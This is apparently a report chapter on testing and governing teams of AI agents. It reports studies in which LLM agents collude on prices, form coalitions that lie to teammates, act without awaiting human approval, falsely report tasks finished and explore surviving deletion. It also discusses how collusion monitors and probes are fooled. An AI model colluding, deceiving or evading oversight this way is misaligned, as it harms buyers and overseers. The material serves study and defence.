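DeepMind's run shows that some agents will report misconduct unprompted, but also that a complaints channel is useless if nobody reads it. The researchers propose graduated sanctions, an idea from the political economist Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage shared resources. The firm might first hold back a suspicious order, then suspend the agent that placed it if the problem recurs. Agents could ask the firm to hold an order but could not suspend each other, because a mistaken or hijacked agent could make false accusations. Neither DeepMind's run nor Ostrom's work shows how often agents' accusations would be wrong.

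Agents that break rules seldom report it unprompted but often admit it when asked. TechRadar reports that only 8 of the 43 agents that gave up AE Studio's token told their users without prompting, while all 43 admitted it when asked directly. Of the 117 that ran the script, 15 volunteered this and 109 admitted it when asked. These totals are larger than the 181 main trials could have produced at the reported rates, so they must include other runs. They still support asking every agent at the end of a task whether it broke any of its rules, which takes little effort.

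Agents' accounts of their reasons are less reliable. In more than 400 violations that followed a teammate's reversal, Check Point's agent never mentioned a teammate. About 90% of the time it gave no explanation, and otherwise it cited an unverified message that the restriction no longer applied. In one run, it had earlier cited its teammates' agreement as a reason to obey. To tell whether a violation spread from a peer, the firm has to check which messages the agent had read beforehand.

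A reporting channel also needs someone with the authority to act on reports. The firm can suspend its own agents, and a marketplace can suspend its members' agents, but on the open web there may be nobody to receive a complaint. Even when someone can act, reporting depends on some agents not taking part in the misconduct. DeepMind's cheating agents took credit that honest agents could have earned, which gave the honest agents a reason to object. If all four laptop suppliers earned more by keeping prices high, none of their agents would have a similar reason to report the others.

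## Recognising and discouraging collusion

Suppose all four suppliers' agents quote $960 a laptop, although each supplier could profitably sell for less. The firm pays too much, but the suppliers earn more, so each agent is serving its own principal well. Training agents to be loyal to their principals therefore does not prevent this kind of collusion. The firm has to recognise it from the outside, but matching quotes can also have innocent causes.

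### Four identical quotes

The suppliers' agents may have agreed on $960 in private messages, or each may have watched the others' public prices and stopped undercutting them. One agent may have set a high price that the others copied. If all four agents run on the same model, they may have reached $960 independently. Or a shortage of memory chips may have raised everyone's costs.

The firm can test some of these explanations by changing what the agents see.

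| Cause of the $960 quotes | Quotes before any agent has seen a rival's price | Likely response when one supplier cuts to $900 |
|---|---|---|
| High costs | Near $960 | Little, because the others would lose money |
| Identical models deciding alone | Near $960 | Little, if each agent ignores its rivals |
| Coordination through public prices | More varied | The others cut their prices for a while, then all drift back up |
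| Private agreement | Near $960, if the agents agreed beforehand | The same retaliation, or a complaint in the private channel |

Real agents may not follow these patterns so neatly, and the first two causes look alike in the table. To tell those two apart, the firm could check component prices or get a quote from a supplier that uses a different model.

The agents' messages can be just as ambiguous. "You take the 14-inch machines and we'll take the 16-inch" might be a joint bid from two small suppliers that couldn't fill the order alone, which gives the firm an extra offer. It might also be a deal between two large suppliers to stop competing, which leaves the firm with one fewer. To tell which, the firm would need to know what each supplier could have offered by itself.

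### The repeated pricing game

Economists explain durable high prices with a repeated game. A number of sellers, n, offer the same product at the same cost, c. In each round, they set their prices at the same time, and buyers purchase Q units from the cheapest seller, or equally from those that tie. If every seller charges a high price, p, each earns

(p − c)Q/n

per round. A seller that charges a cent less takes all the sales and earns almost (p − c)Q. It can do this only once, because the others then sell at cost for good and nobody makes any more profit.

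Whether undercutting is worthwhile depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value today of a dollar earned in the next round. It is lower if sellers are impatient or if the market might close before the next round. Keeping the high price forever is worth the profit per round times 1 + δ + δ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − δ). Collusion therefore holds if

(p − c)Q / (n(1 − δ)) ≥ (p − c)Q

The term (p − c)Q cancels, which leaves

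δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Four sellers, each with a unit cost of 10, collude on a price of 20 and sell a total of 100 units per round. Together they earn 1,000 a round, or 250 each. A seller that drops its price to 19.99 earns 999 once. With a discount factor of 0.75, earning 250 a round forever is worth 250 ÷ 0.25 = 1,000, so the seller has no reason to undercut. With a discount factor of 0.5, it is worth only 500, so undercutting is more profitable.

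The threshold rises with the number of sellers, from 0.5 for two to 0.875 for eight. It doesn't depend on the price, so if buyers keep purchasing the same amount, sellers that can sustain a price of 11 can also sustain 20.

Agents that update their prices every hour barely discount the next round, so four of them would easily pass the test. But passing only means that a high price can last once they reach it. Selling at cost in every round is also stable, whatever the discount factor, and the formula doesn't predict which outcome the agents will reach.

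### What pricing agents do

Anthropic ran a version of this game with three to eight agents, each trying to maximise its own profit and all paying the same wholesale price. In some runs, the agents had a private channel. In the first round, one agent used it to point out that a price war would hurt everyone's margins, and offered to coordinate who would cover which niches. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

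Removing every direct channel did not stop the agents, which then matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board. Identical prices alone wouldn't prove collusion, because sellers with the same costs would also match if competition drove their prices down to cost. Anthropic describes the result as collusion, so the matched prices were presumably above cost.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) looks more closely at agents that can communicate only through prices. In the main experiment, two firms each had a pricing agent based on GPT-4, and each run lasted 300 rounds. After every round, each agent saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profit, and wrote notes for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit. They didn't mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was also a language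 model.

The researchers tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One version repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. The other encouraged more exploration and mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the profit wording led to higher prices and near-monopoly profits.

| | Profit wording | Undercutting wording |
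|---|---|---|
| Share of the 221 notes about avoiding a price war | 60.4% | 39.6% |
| Change in price associated with a $1 change by the competitor in the previous round | $0.10 | $0.02 |
| Change in price associated with a $1 change in the agent's own previous price | $0.48 | $0.28 |

The notes help explain the high prices. To test whether the notes influenced the agents' decisions, Fish and colleagues rewound runs to an earlier round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set a substantially higher price than in the original run. Replacing the notes with a plan to undercut lowered the price by about 5% of the full monopoly markup.

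The theory assumes that one price cut ends all profit, but the agents did not behave that way. Even with the profit wording, a $1 cut by the competitor was associated with a cut of only about ten cents in the next round. Some agents also charged more than a monopolist would, which reduces the sellers' own profits. This looks more like excessive caution about cutting prices than a carefully enforced cartel. A monitor searching the notes for a conspiracy would probably find little, because only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war.

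GPT-4 is now an old model, but the paper's latest version, from August 2026, reports similar results with GPT-5.2. The findings also held when demand was noisy or uneven and when the firms used different kinds of pricing agents. Agents behaved similarly when bidding in auctions, which are closer to how suppliers compete for a laptop order. But the main experiment had only two sellers, which makes collusion easiest, and its market was much simpler than a real one.

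Agents can also avoid competing by dividing the market. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier work in which firms run by language models chose how much of each product to sell and came to specialise in different products without communicating directly. A buyer in such a market might receive only one serious offer for each type of laptop, and so would see no matching prices to investigate.

When agents can send messages, they may collude openly. Anderson reports that Claude lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels in Vending-Bench Arena. The cartels and other misconduct disappeared when Anthropic changed the training for Claude Opus 4.8. A developer's choices can therefore affect collusion even when the market stays the same, but the newer model might still silently match prices, as in the other experiments.

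Evidence from real markets is less direct. Fish and colleagues note that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI for pricing. They also cite a 2026 study by Adams and others, which found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. That could reflect collusion, or the software may have been better at finding customers willing to pay more.

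### Collusion within a team

Agents that are supposed to share one goal can collude against the rest of their team. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) define this as coordination by a subset of agents, called a coalition, that steers the team away from its intended objective while its members still appear to take part. They measure the damage as regret, the difference between the team's score and the best possible score. Where the best possible score cannot be calculated, they use the score the team gets without collusion instead.

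Suppose four of the firm's purchasing agents each choose one order from a shared list. Each order earns a score that depends on how well it suits the agent. Agents A and B secretly cooperate. They take the orders that suit C and D best, then falsely claim that the other good orders are already taken.

| Agent | Score in the best plan | Actual score | Best score from changing only its own choice | Agent's regret |
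|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (coalition) | 8 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| B (coalition) | 8 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| D | 10 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Team | 36 | 28 | | |

The team's regret is 36 − 28 = 8. An agent's own regret is how much more it could have scored by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. The coalition advantage is the other agents' average regret minus the coalition's average regret, which here is 3 − 0 = 3.

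The firm would need both measures. If C and D had ignored the lie and taken the best orders left, each would have scored 8 with no regret, and the coalition advantage would be zero. But the team's total would be 34, two short of the best plan, because A and B took orders that suited the others better. A team with no coalition can have high regret just because its agents choose badly, so a comparison with ordinary runs matters.

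Nakamura and colleagues used these measures on simulated teams that assigned software tickets, moved patients and supplies between hospitals, or scheduled meetings. In the main test, they ran teams with one public channel, then gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel as well, without suggesting any improper use for it. They repeated this with 19 models. GPT-5.4 rated the evidence of collusion in the agents' messages from 0 to 5.

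The private channel increased the coalition advantage for 11 of the 19 models, about as many as chance alone would produce, and the average increase was not statistically significant. Message ratings rose significantly, but only by 0.51 points on average. When the researchers instructed the pair to maximise their joint reward, the coalition advantage rose for 15 models, and the message rating rose by at least one point for 15.

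According to the paper's abstract, most models tend to collude without instruction. The paper's statistics support a narrower claim, that a private channel makes agents' messages look more collusive. This increase may partly reflect ordinary cooperation. In one private message reproduced in the paper, an agent claims a task that suits it and suggests that the pair avoid duplicating work. The design also can't separate the effect of secrecy from that of having an extra way to communicate.

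GPT-4.1-mini may be an exception. In a larger test with 50 pairs of runs, a private channel significantly increased the model's coalition advantage. Nakamura and colleagues chose this model for the test because it had already shown a large increase, so they treat the result as exploratory.

Which agents collude can matter as much as how many do. In the hospital simulation, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared supplies achieved their aims more reliably than coalitions of department agents. In the laptop purchase, the purchasing agent assigns the work and controls the budget, so the firm would worry more if the research agent colluded with it than with a helper that formats documents.

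### Reading outcomes, messages and model internals

Each way of looking for collusion misses something.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss or mistake | What the investigator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Who lost, who gained and by how much | Failed attempts; high costs or poor choices that look like collusion | Results and an estimate of the honest outcome |
| Messages | An explicit agreement, and who proposed it | Agreements that nobody states; teamwork that looks suspicious | Access to every channel |
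| Model internals | Signs that an agent holds a collusive instruction or goal | Whether the agent will act on it | Access to each model's internal activity |

Messages often provide the clearest evidence of collusion, but agents may coordinate in ways that someone reading their messages would miss. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) therefore used probes, which are small classifiers trained on the numbers a model computes internally as it writes. They scored each agent with a probe and combined the scores to decide whether some of the agents were colluding.

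The researchers trained probes on simulated committee meetings with four open models, then tested them on a different task where attempts to detect collusion by reading messages had failed. For each model, the best method reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen colluding group gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The probes worked less well on collusion that developed without instructions.

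In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) argue that probes' high scores in detecting collusion can be misleading. In earlier tests, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. Their benchmark of 2,500 committee meetings and 1,476 code reviews includes agents that received the same instruction and refused it.

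A probe trained with Rose and colleagues' method couldn't distinguish colluders from these refusers, with an AUROC of 0.46. Mohsin and Rahman's own best probe separated the two groups perfectly, but its score fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction and private messages from the text the model was processing. Another published detector, which they rebuilt from its description, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

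The timing of a test can also inflate a detector's score. The committees voted at the end of each meeting, and Rose and colleagues' core test scored meetings after the vote. A simple rule that flags any vote for the colluders' preferred option then reached an AUROC of 0.99, but it detected nothing before the vote, when a warning would be most useful.

Comparing the probe with monitors that read public messages can also be unfair. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the group's preferred option before the vote, so the messages contained little evidence of collusion. Even a classifier that knew every member's public position in every round caught only 5% of attempts when it could wrongly flag no more than 1% of honest meetings. The probe did better largely because the model had seen an instruction that the public messages never revealed.

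Mohsin and Rahman tested whether probes can detect a decision to collude, and not only an instruction, by giving agents identical instructions and letting them choose whether to collude. A probe trained on these choices still separated colluders from refusers after the instruction was gone, with an AUROC of 0.73. In committee meetings with the instruction in place, the best version of the probe caught 45% of attempts at a 1% false alarm rate.

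Even at that rate, most alarms could be false. If ten of 1,000 groups colluded, the probe would catch four or five of them and wrongly flag about ten honest groups, so roughly two in three alarms would be false. A flag would therefore work better as a reason to investigate than as grounds for punishment.

Probes may be most useful when nobody can see the instruction, for example after an attacker hijacks an agent. Mohsin and Rahman also trained a collusive goal into a model, so that no text mentioned it. Their instruction probe separated the resulting agents from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.995, but at its original threshold it also flagged 21% to 28% of honest runs. On another team's examples, in which agents colluded openly without instructions, the same probe did no better than guessing. A simple classifier that counted words reached an AUROC of 0.89 on those examples, because the agents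 had discussed their plans in the channel.

The laptop buyer can use few of these methods on its suppliers. It can't inspect the models behind their agents or read messages between them, so it has to rely on prices and how they respond to changes. A marketplace could also read messages sent through its own system. The firm has more options with its own agents, but it can't probe a commercial model it reaches only through the developer's online service.

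### Making collusion harder

The pricing game helps compare deterrents because each changes the condition under which the high price holds. The table uses the same four sellers and gives the point at which collusion stops paying for discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99.

| Change | Condition for collusion to hold | Fails at δ = 0.9 | Fails at δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers face the same rivals in the next round with probability m | δm ≥ 0.75 | m below 83% | m below 76% |
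| Rivals take k rounds to respond to a price cut | δ<sup>k</sup> ≥ 0.75 | 3 rounds | 29 rounds |
| One order is K times the usual size | 750K ≤ 250δ/(1 − δ) | More than 3 times | More than 33 times |
| More sellers compete | δ ≥ 1 − 1/n | 11 sellers | 101 sellers |

Changing partners is the only measure in the table that works almost as well when sellers are very patient. The firm could approve eight suppliers and randomly invite two to bid on each order. Any given pair would then have a one in 28 chance of meeting again in the next round, which leaves little opportunity to retaliate. The calculation assumes that sellers retaliate only against rivals that undercut them. If a public record showed which sellers had cut prices, every later rival could punish them. The experiments with pricing agents described earlier kept the same sellers together, so they don't show how well rotation works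 in practice.

Limiting shared signals makes a price cut harder for other suppliers to detect. The firm could collect sealed quotes and tell the losers only that they had lost. Closing private channels is not enough, since Anthropic's agents colluded through a public listings board. Even with sealed quotes, suppliers may still detect a price cut, because one that normally wins a quarter of the orders will notice if it wins none. Hiding prices also makes it harder for buyers to compare offers, which they do using public listings.

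Sellers that use different models are less likely to make identical choices, but the condition for sustaining a high price is the same whichever models they use. Fish and colleagues still found high prices when the firms' pricing agents differed. A buyer should therefore not assume that four suppliers are competing because they use four different models.

The firm can change suppliers' incentives by varying the size of its orders. If the 40 offices occasionally combined their purchases, the winner would gain much more from undercutting than it would on a normal order. Attracting new sellers would also help, but the table shows that adding a few makes little difference when the existing sellers are patient.

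The wording of an agent's instructions also affects prices. In Fish and colleagues' experiment, agents set lower prices when their instructions mentioned that lower prices sell more units, but suppliers write the instructions and profit from wording that raises prices. A marketplace could perhaps require neutral wording, though it would first have to establish which wording is neutral. Syrnikov and others, as cited by Rose and colleagues, found that prohibitions alone do not prevent collusion when agents are under pressure to optimise.

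The firm can enforce a prohibition on collusion within its own team by monitoring. Nakamura and colleagues instructed two agents to collude, then had a monitor read their private channel and report any secret coordination to the whole team. The average coalition advantage fell from 3.8 to 0.4. In a separate test, agents spread false claims about a colleague's availability. Giving the other agents a reliable record of that colleague's schedule reduced the number who believed the claims from eight of 40 to none. Both remedies require access to the channels and the facts, which the firm has for its own agents but not for its suppliers'.

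### Agreement and parallel pricing in law

Whether a price breaks competition law depends heavily on how sellers arrived at it. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits anticompetitive agreements and "concerted practices" between companies. Parallel pricing alone generally breaks neither rule. A petrol station may match the price across the road if it decides to independently. To infer an agreement, courts look for further evidence, such as private messages or conduct that would make no commercial sense without one.

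Price fixing is still illegal when software carries it out. In 2015, David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, agreed to plead guilty in the United States to fixing prices with competitors. They had made the agreement themselves and used pricing software to carry it out. If the suppliers' agents instead set minimum prices in a private channel, their messages would be strong evidence of an agreement, but a supplier might argue that it never authorised one.

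American prosecutors have signalled that they may not accept this excuse. Fish and colleagues quote a May 2026 speech by Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department, who said, "'The model did it' is not compliance." The speech suggests that a company should be able to explain how its pricing agent works, though it doesn't have the force of a court ruling.

Matching prices through a public listings board is much harder to prosecute, even if buyers lose just as much. If the agents never communicated and nobody intended to collude, there may be no agreement to find. Fish and colleagues cite the economist Timo Klein's warning that companies may not know what strategy their algorithms have learned.

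Recent statutes mainly address software that several competitors share. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. It prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and it prohibits coercing another business into adopting the algorithm's recommended price. It also makes conspiracy claims harder to dismiss early. New York's law, in force since December 2025, applies only to rental housing and restricts landlords' use of software that combines data from several owners and recommends rents.

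The California law could apply if all four laptop suppliers agreed to follow the recommendations of one pricing company. It is much less clear that the law would apply if they separately rented the same general-purpose model and each gave it only public prices, because the plaintiff would still have to show agreement or coercion.

A supplier that wants to stay within the law cannot rely on asking its model whether it would cause collusion. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, whether it would lead a seller to collude, and the answer was no, but GPT-4 also set the high prices in their main experiment.

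## Testing the agents together

A model's description of its own conduct is weak evidence, so testers give it tasks and watch what it does. They usually test one agent at a time. If the firm tests its purchasing, research, negotiation and payment agents separately and all four pass, it still hasn't tested the handoffs between them or how one agent responds when another misbehaves.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude in a spying campaign. According to Anderson, one agent split the campaign into subtasks that each looked harmless, and other agents carried them out. Testing whether each sub-agent refuses harmful requests could therefore have missed the problem.

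### Agents that stop waiting for approval

An agent is corrigible if it allows people to correct it or shut it down. The original definition, which Soares and others proposed in 2015, was broader. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), it also required that an agent not deceive or manipulate its programmers, that it tend to repair broken safety measures, and that it preserve people's ability to shut it down as the agent changes.

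*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that corrigible agents can form a group that isn't corrigible. It uses a narrower definition of corrigibility that suits calculation. An agent with a planned action can carry it out, wait for a person to approve or veto it, or switch itself off. The agent is corrigible if it expects waiting to turn out at least as well as either alternative.

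Waiting helps an agent that is unsure whether its action would do good, because the person knows the answer and usually vetoes a harmful action. The drawback is that people make mistakes. Suppose the agent's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how error-prone the person is. The agent then waits only if

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

When σ and β both equal 1, the limit is 0.5. An agent that expects a benefit above 0.5 acts without asking, and one that expects a loss above 0.5 switches itself off.

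In Agrawal and colleagues' example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one manager oversees both. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of a shared budget and the second gets 60%. Each cell of the table gives the first agent's expected value, then the second's.

| | Second agent acts | Second agent waits | Second agent switches off |
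|---|---|---|---|
| First agent acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| First agent waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| First agent switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the second agent is off, the first does best by waiting, which it values at 0.49 compared with 0.48 for acting. The same is true of the second agent when the first is off, so someone testing them separately would find both corrigible. But if the second agent is on and waits, the first prefers to act, because otherwise the manager might run only the second agent's campaign, which the first expects to lose money. Once the first agent acts, the second prefers to act too. Both acting is the only stable outcome, and both agents expect less from it than from both waiting.

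Corrigibility carries over to the group when the effects of the agents' actions simply add up. Two purchasing agents that buy for different offices from separate budgets nearly meet this condition. A shared budget or a small bonus for acting together can break it. For example, an agent that expects a benefit of 0.4 waits when it is alone. If a second agent is going ahead and a joint order would add 0.15, the first agent expects 0.55 and stops waiting.

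The proof shows that testing agents separately can't guarantee that the group is safe, but it doesn't show how often groups fail. The advertising agents were already close to the limit of 0.5, although Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure with many other ways of combining the agents' effects. Their agents choose simultaneously, can't communicate and can override the manager's off switch. A firm can prevent such an override. For example, if the bank requires an approval that only the manager can issue, the payment agent can't pay early, whatever it expects to gain.

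In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues analyse two countries' cyber-defence systems. In one stable outcome, both systems wait for approval, and in the other, both act without it. Such a pair could pass one joint test and fail the next, so testing all the agents together once isn't enough either.

### Ethical standards lost in a team

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested how conduct changes when agents work as a team. They gave 12 tasks to a single agent and to an organisation of agents that ran on the same model but had different roles. In ten tasks, the agents had to write a business proposal, such as a plan to raise a regional bank's profits, in a situation where US regulators had accused a real company of breaking the law. In the other two, they had to write software. One was a news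 recommender that would get more views if it promoted misinformation. The other was a policy for treating hospital patients who might have sepsis, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

The main results come from Claude Opus 4.1. On average, organisations scored higher than single agents on the business goal and lower on ethics. The proposals' ethics scores measured, on a scale from 1 to 7, how closely they followed Anthropic's published principles for Claude. Organisations' proposals scored 2.92 points lower than single agents'. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused more often and refusals received a perfect score, but without refusals it was still 2.27 points. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them gave the single agents' proposals an average of 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the organisations'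 0.38.

Shen and colleagues trace the gap to how the organisations divided the work. A single agent saw the whole problem and always considered the ethics of the proposal. In an organisation, agents with broad roles raised concerns, but those asked only for financial projections or a web search did not. Agents that were focused on their own subtasks ignored the objections, then left the objectors out of later emails. Reviewers often just ran existing tests and approved the work. In one run, an agent approved a script that maximised misinformation, even though it had built a more balanced algorithm itself.

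The laptop purchase could fail in the same way. Suppose the manager rules out suppliers that regulators have fined for using forced labour, but the purchasing agent asks the research agent only for the ten lowest prices. The research agent may behave perfectly when tested alone and still shortlist a supplier the manager ruled out.

A newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, narrowed the ethics gap on some tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 for the proposals and from 0.15 to 0.01 for sepsis treatment, but stayed at 0.14 for news recommendations. News recommendations were also the only setting in which the single agents improved significantly, so it would have been wrong to infer from their better scores that the organisation had closed the gap.

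Neither OpenAI model in the study showed a consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics in both arrangements, and GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the required format. All five models in the study are now old. The tasks also deliberately set profit against ethics, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to routine purchasing.

### Ten conditions with malicious agents

A firm can test its own team by making each agent malicious in turn, through instructions or a script, while the others work normally. It can then do the same with each pair, because two agents together may defeat a check that would stop either one alone. The purchasing team has four agents and six possible pairs, so it needs ten test conditions.

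| Malicious agents | Example of what they attempt | Safeguard under test |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | Orders payment of an invented invoice | Software that compares invoices with accepted quotes |
| Research | Leaves the cheapest supplier off the shortlist | A checker that does its own search |
| Negotiation | Tells a supplier the firm's maximum price | A lower limit in the agent's instructions |
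| Payment | Sends the deposit to another account | A payment token tied to one recipient |
| Purchasing and research | Choose a favoured supplier and invent reviews to justify it | A checker that opens the original reviews |
| Purchasing and negotiation | Raise the price limit, then accept a bad offer | A limit that only the manager can change |
| Purchasing and payment | Pay an invented invoice and omit it from the summary | A bank statement that goes directly to the manager |
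| Research and negotiation | Shortlist one supplier and accept its first price | A minimum number of independent quotes |
| Research and payment | Record a false account number, then pay it | Account details from the marketplace's register |
| Negotiation and payment | Agree to an unnecessary deposit, then pay it | The manager's approval of the final terms |

A malicious agent should have the same permissions in testing that it would have in deployment. Each run also needs a measurable outcome, such as money sent to the wrong account, private facts disclosed, or the team's regret. The firm should include ordinary runs for comparison, which also show how often the safeguards block honest work.

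The next step is to run the team without an attacker, on tasks that conflict or can't be done. Finance could ask for the cheapest laptops while engineering insists on 32 gigabytes of memory. Or the manager could request 50 machines for $50,000 when no supplier sells that model for less than $1,200. In both cases, the agents should stop and ask. The sabotage among Anthropic's programming agents began with conflicting tasks, and Check Point's agent opened the prohibited folder when it couldn't finish its report any other way. Tests that cover only attackers would miss important failures like these.

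### How many runs each condition needs

The formula for errors along a delegation chain also works for independent test runs. If a failure occurs in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in 299 runs is 1 − 0.99<sup>299</sup>, or just over 95%. Testing ten conditions with 299 runs each takes 2,990 runs.

| True failure rate | Runs per condition for a 95% chance of seeing it | Runs for ten conditions |
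|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 290 |
| 5% | 59 | 590 |
| 1% | 299 | 2,990 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 29,950 |

A short test without failures is only weak evidence that failures are rare. If the firm sees no failures in 60 runs, the true failure rate could still be about 5%, or one bad purchase in 20.

Even 2,990 runs may miss a failure. If each of the ten conditions had a 1% failure rate, the firm would have only a 60% chance of seeing a failure in every condition. Raising that to 95% would take 525 runs per condition, or 5,250 in all. To save money, the firm could start with 29 runs of each condition and fix the common failures before it pays for the rest.

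The formula is also valid only if the runs are a fair sample of what the agents will face. Repeating one prompt 299 times tests only one attack on one laptop order, so the firm should vary the suppliers, the prices and the attacker's strategy. A weak attack would make any team look safe. The firm can guard against this by first confirming that each attack succeeds when the safeguards are off.

The number of conditions grows quickly with the number of agents. Adding stand-ins for the four suppliers' agents raises the count from ten to 36, which takes 10,764 runs. Testing the firm's 40 office purchasing agents would take 820 conditions and more than 245,000 runs. A firm of that size would have to test a few agents from each role and concentrate on the pairs with the most access to money and data.

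### Two weeks of live attacks

Test plans like this one cover only the failures that somebody has thought of. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) looked for others in a live system of six OpenClaw agents, four running on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, a chat server, persistent memory and unrestricted ability to run commands. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks talking to the agents and trying to make them fail.

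The paper describes 11 cases. Agents obeyed people who didn't own them, disclosed sensitive information and passed unsafe practices to one another. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the system's state showed that it hadn't.

In one case, a researcher who didn't own the agent asked it to keep a fictional password secret, then to delete the email about it. The agent had no tool for deleting email. When the researcher kept pressing, the agent asked for confirmation and then reset its email program. It lost access to its own email and didn't properly check that the secret was gone.

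On the project's website, Bau Lab (2026) reports that the same agent refused at least 14 variants of a prompt injection, a more conventional attack. It would therefore have scored well on a benchmark of injections, although a persistent stranger could talk it into disabling its own email.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist and did not estimate how often they occur. They departed from OpenClaw's security recommendations, which warn against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent, so a more careful set-up might have prevented some of the failures. People initiated most of the agents' actions, and the agents rarely used their scheduling tools to work alone, so the trial is better evidence about agents that deal with many people than about teams of agents that run unattended.

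### Sixteen days in simulated worlds

A simulation lets researchers plan an attack and watch its effects for days. Emergence AI, a start-up that builds AI agents for businesses, published two such simulations in 2026. The second had eight worlds with ten agents each and ran for 16 days, according to Techno-Science's *These AI agents spot the trap… then fall into it anyway*. The researchers hid malicious instructions in content, introduced false information, and made some agents' private memories available to others. None of the eight worlds withstood all three attacks.

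Some agents recognised the malicious content and warned their neighbours, but kept interacting with it. Some of the planted instructions also entered the agents' memories. In one case, agents returned to a planted address about 46 hours after the attack. A tester who checked only on the first day might have thought the danger had passed. In the laptop purchase, a planted bank account number could stay in the payment agent's memory until the next order, so a test should continue through at least one more purchase.

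The simulation is also relevant to corrigibility. Barkley (2026) reports in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* that agents explored ways to survive deletion when they believed people might end the experiment. According to *Нова притеснителна симулация*, from the Bulgarian outlet Actualno, the researchers had planted a false claim that lawmakers were preparing to shut down the agents' world. Looking for a way to survive differs from resisting a shutdown, and neither article describes an agent that prevented one.

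Press accounts of the study disagree on some basic facts. *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* (Angelo, 2026) reports eight simulations, while Barkley counts seven worlds. Actualno adds that a world populated only by Grok agents ended on the fourth day, when the agents ran out of energy. Emergence built the environment to expose weaknesses, and it has a commercial interest in showing that businesses need more than a model's own safeguards.

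The study also has at most eight independent results, despite its 80 agents, because agents in the same world influence one another. Even if the worlds were otherwise alike, failures in all eight would be consistent with up to 31% of such worlds withstanding all three attacks.

In Emergence's first simulation, published in May 2026, agents misbehaved in a way that testing one model alone did not reveal. Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds* describes five worlds that ran for 15 days under rules against theft, violence and deception. Agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 obeyed the rules when they had a world to themselves, but committed theft and intimidation in a world they shared with other models. There was only one mixed world, so the difference could be due to chance. The result is still a good reason for the firm to build its stand-in suppliers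 on several models, since the real suppliers will probably use different ones.

### What each kind of test can show

| Kind of test | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | How often a known failure occurs, and whether a change to the system reduces it | New attacks, and effects that take days to appear |
| Simulation | How an attack spreads or returns, and what happens when the tester changes one condition | Anything the designers left out of the simulated world |
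| Live trial | Failures nobody predicted, with real tools and real people | How common the failures are, and what caused them |

Long simulations and live trials are better than short tests for finding effects that build up over time. Emergence AI's *Emergence World* argues that short tests aren't built to reveal how agents form coalitions, drift from their starting rules or influence agents based on other models. The AI Village, a live trial, has run for more than a year. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* reports that it has grown from four agents working two hours a day to 27 working eight hours a day. In one case there, an empty file convinced agents that an invented contact list was real, a scenario a test designer probably wouldn't have thought of.

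The firm could start with a short live trial, using play money, in which its own staff attack the purchasing team. It could recreate each surprising failure in a simulation to find the cause, then add a test for it to the set it reruns after every change.

### Multi-agent tests in system cards

A firm that rents its models may get little help from the developer's own tests. In August 2026, Anderson found very few multi-agent tests in system cards, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a new model and what the results were. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 included some basic tests of what groups of agents can do. The only other multi-agent test in any card was Vending-Bench Arena, the simulated business competition in which an earlier Claude model lied and formed cartels.

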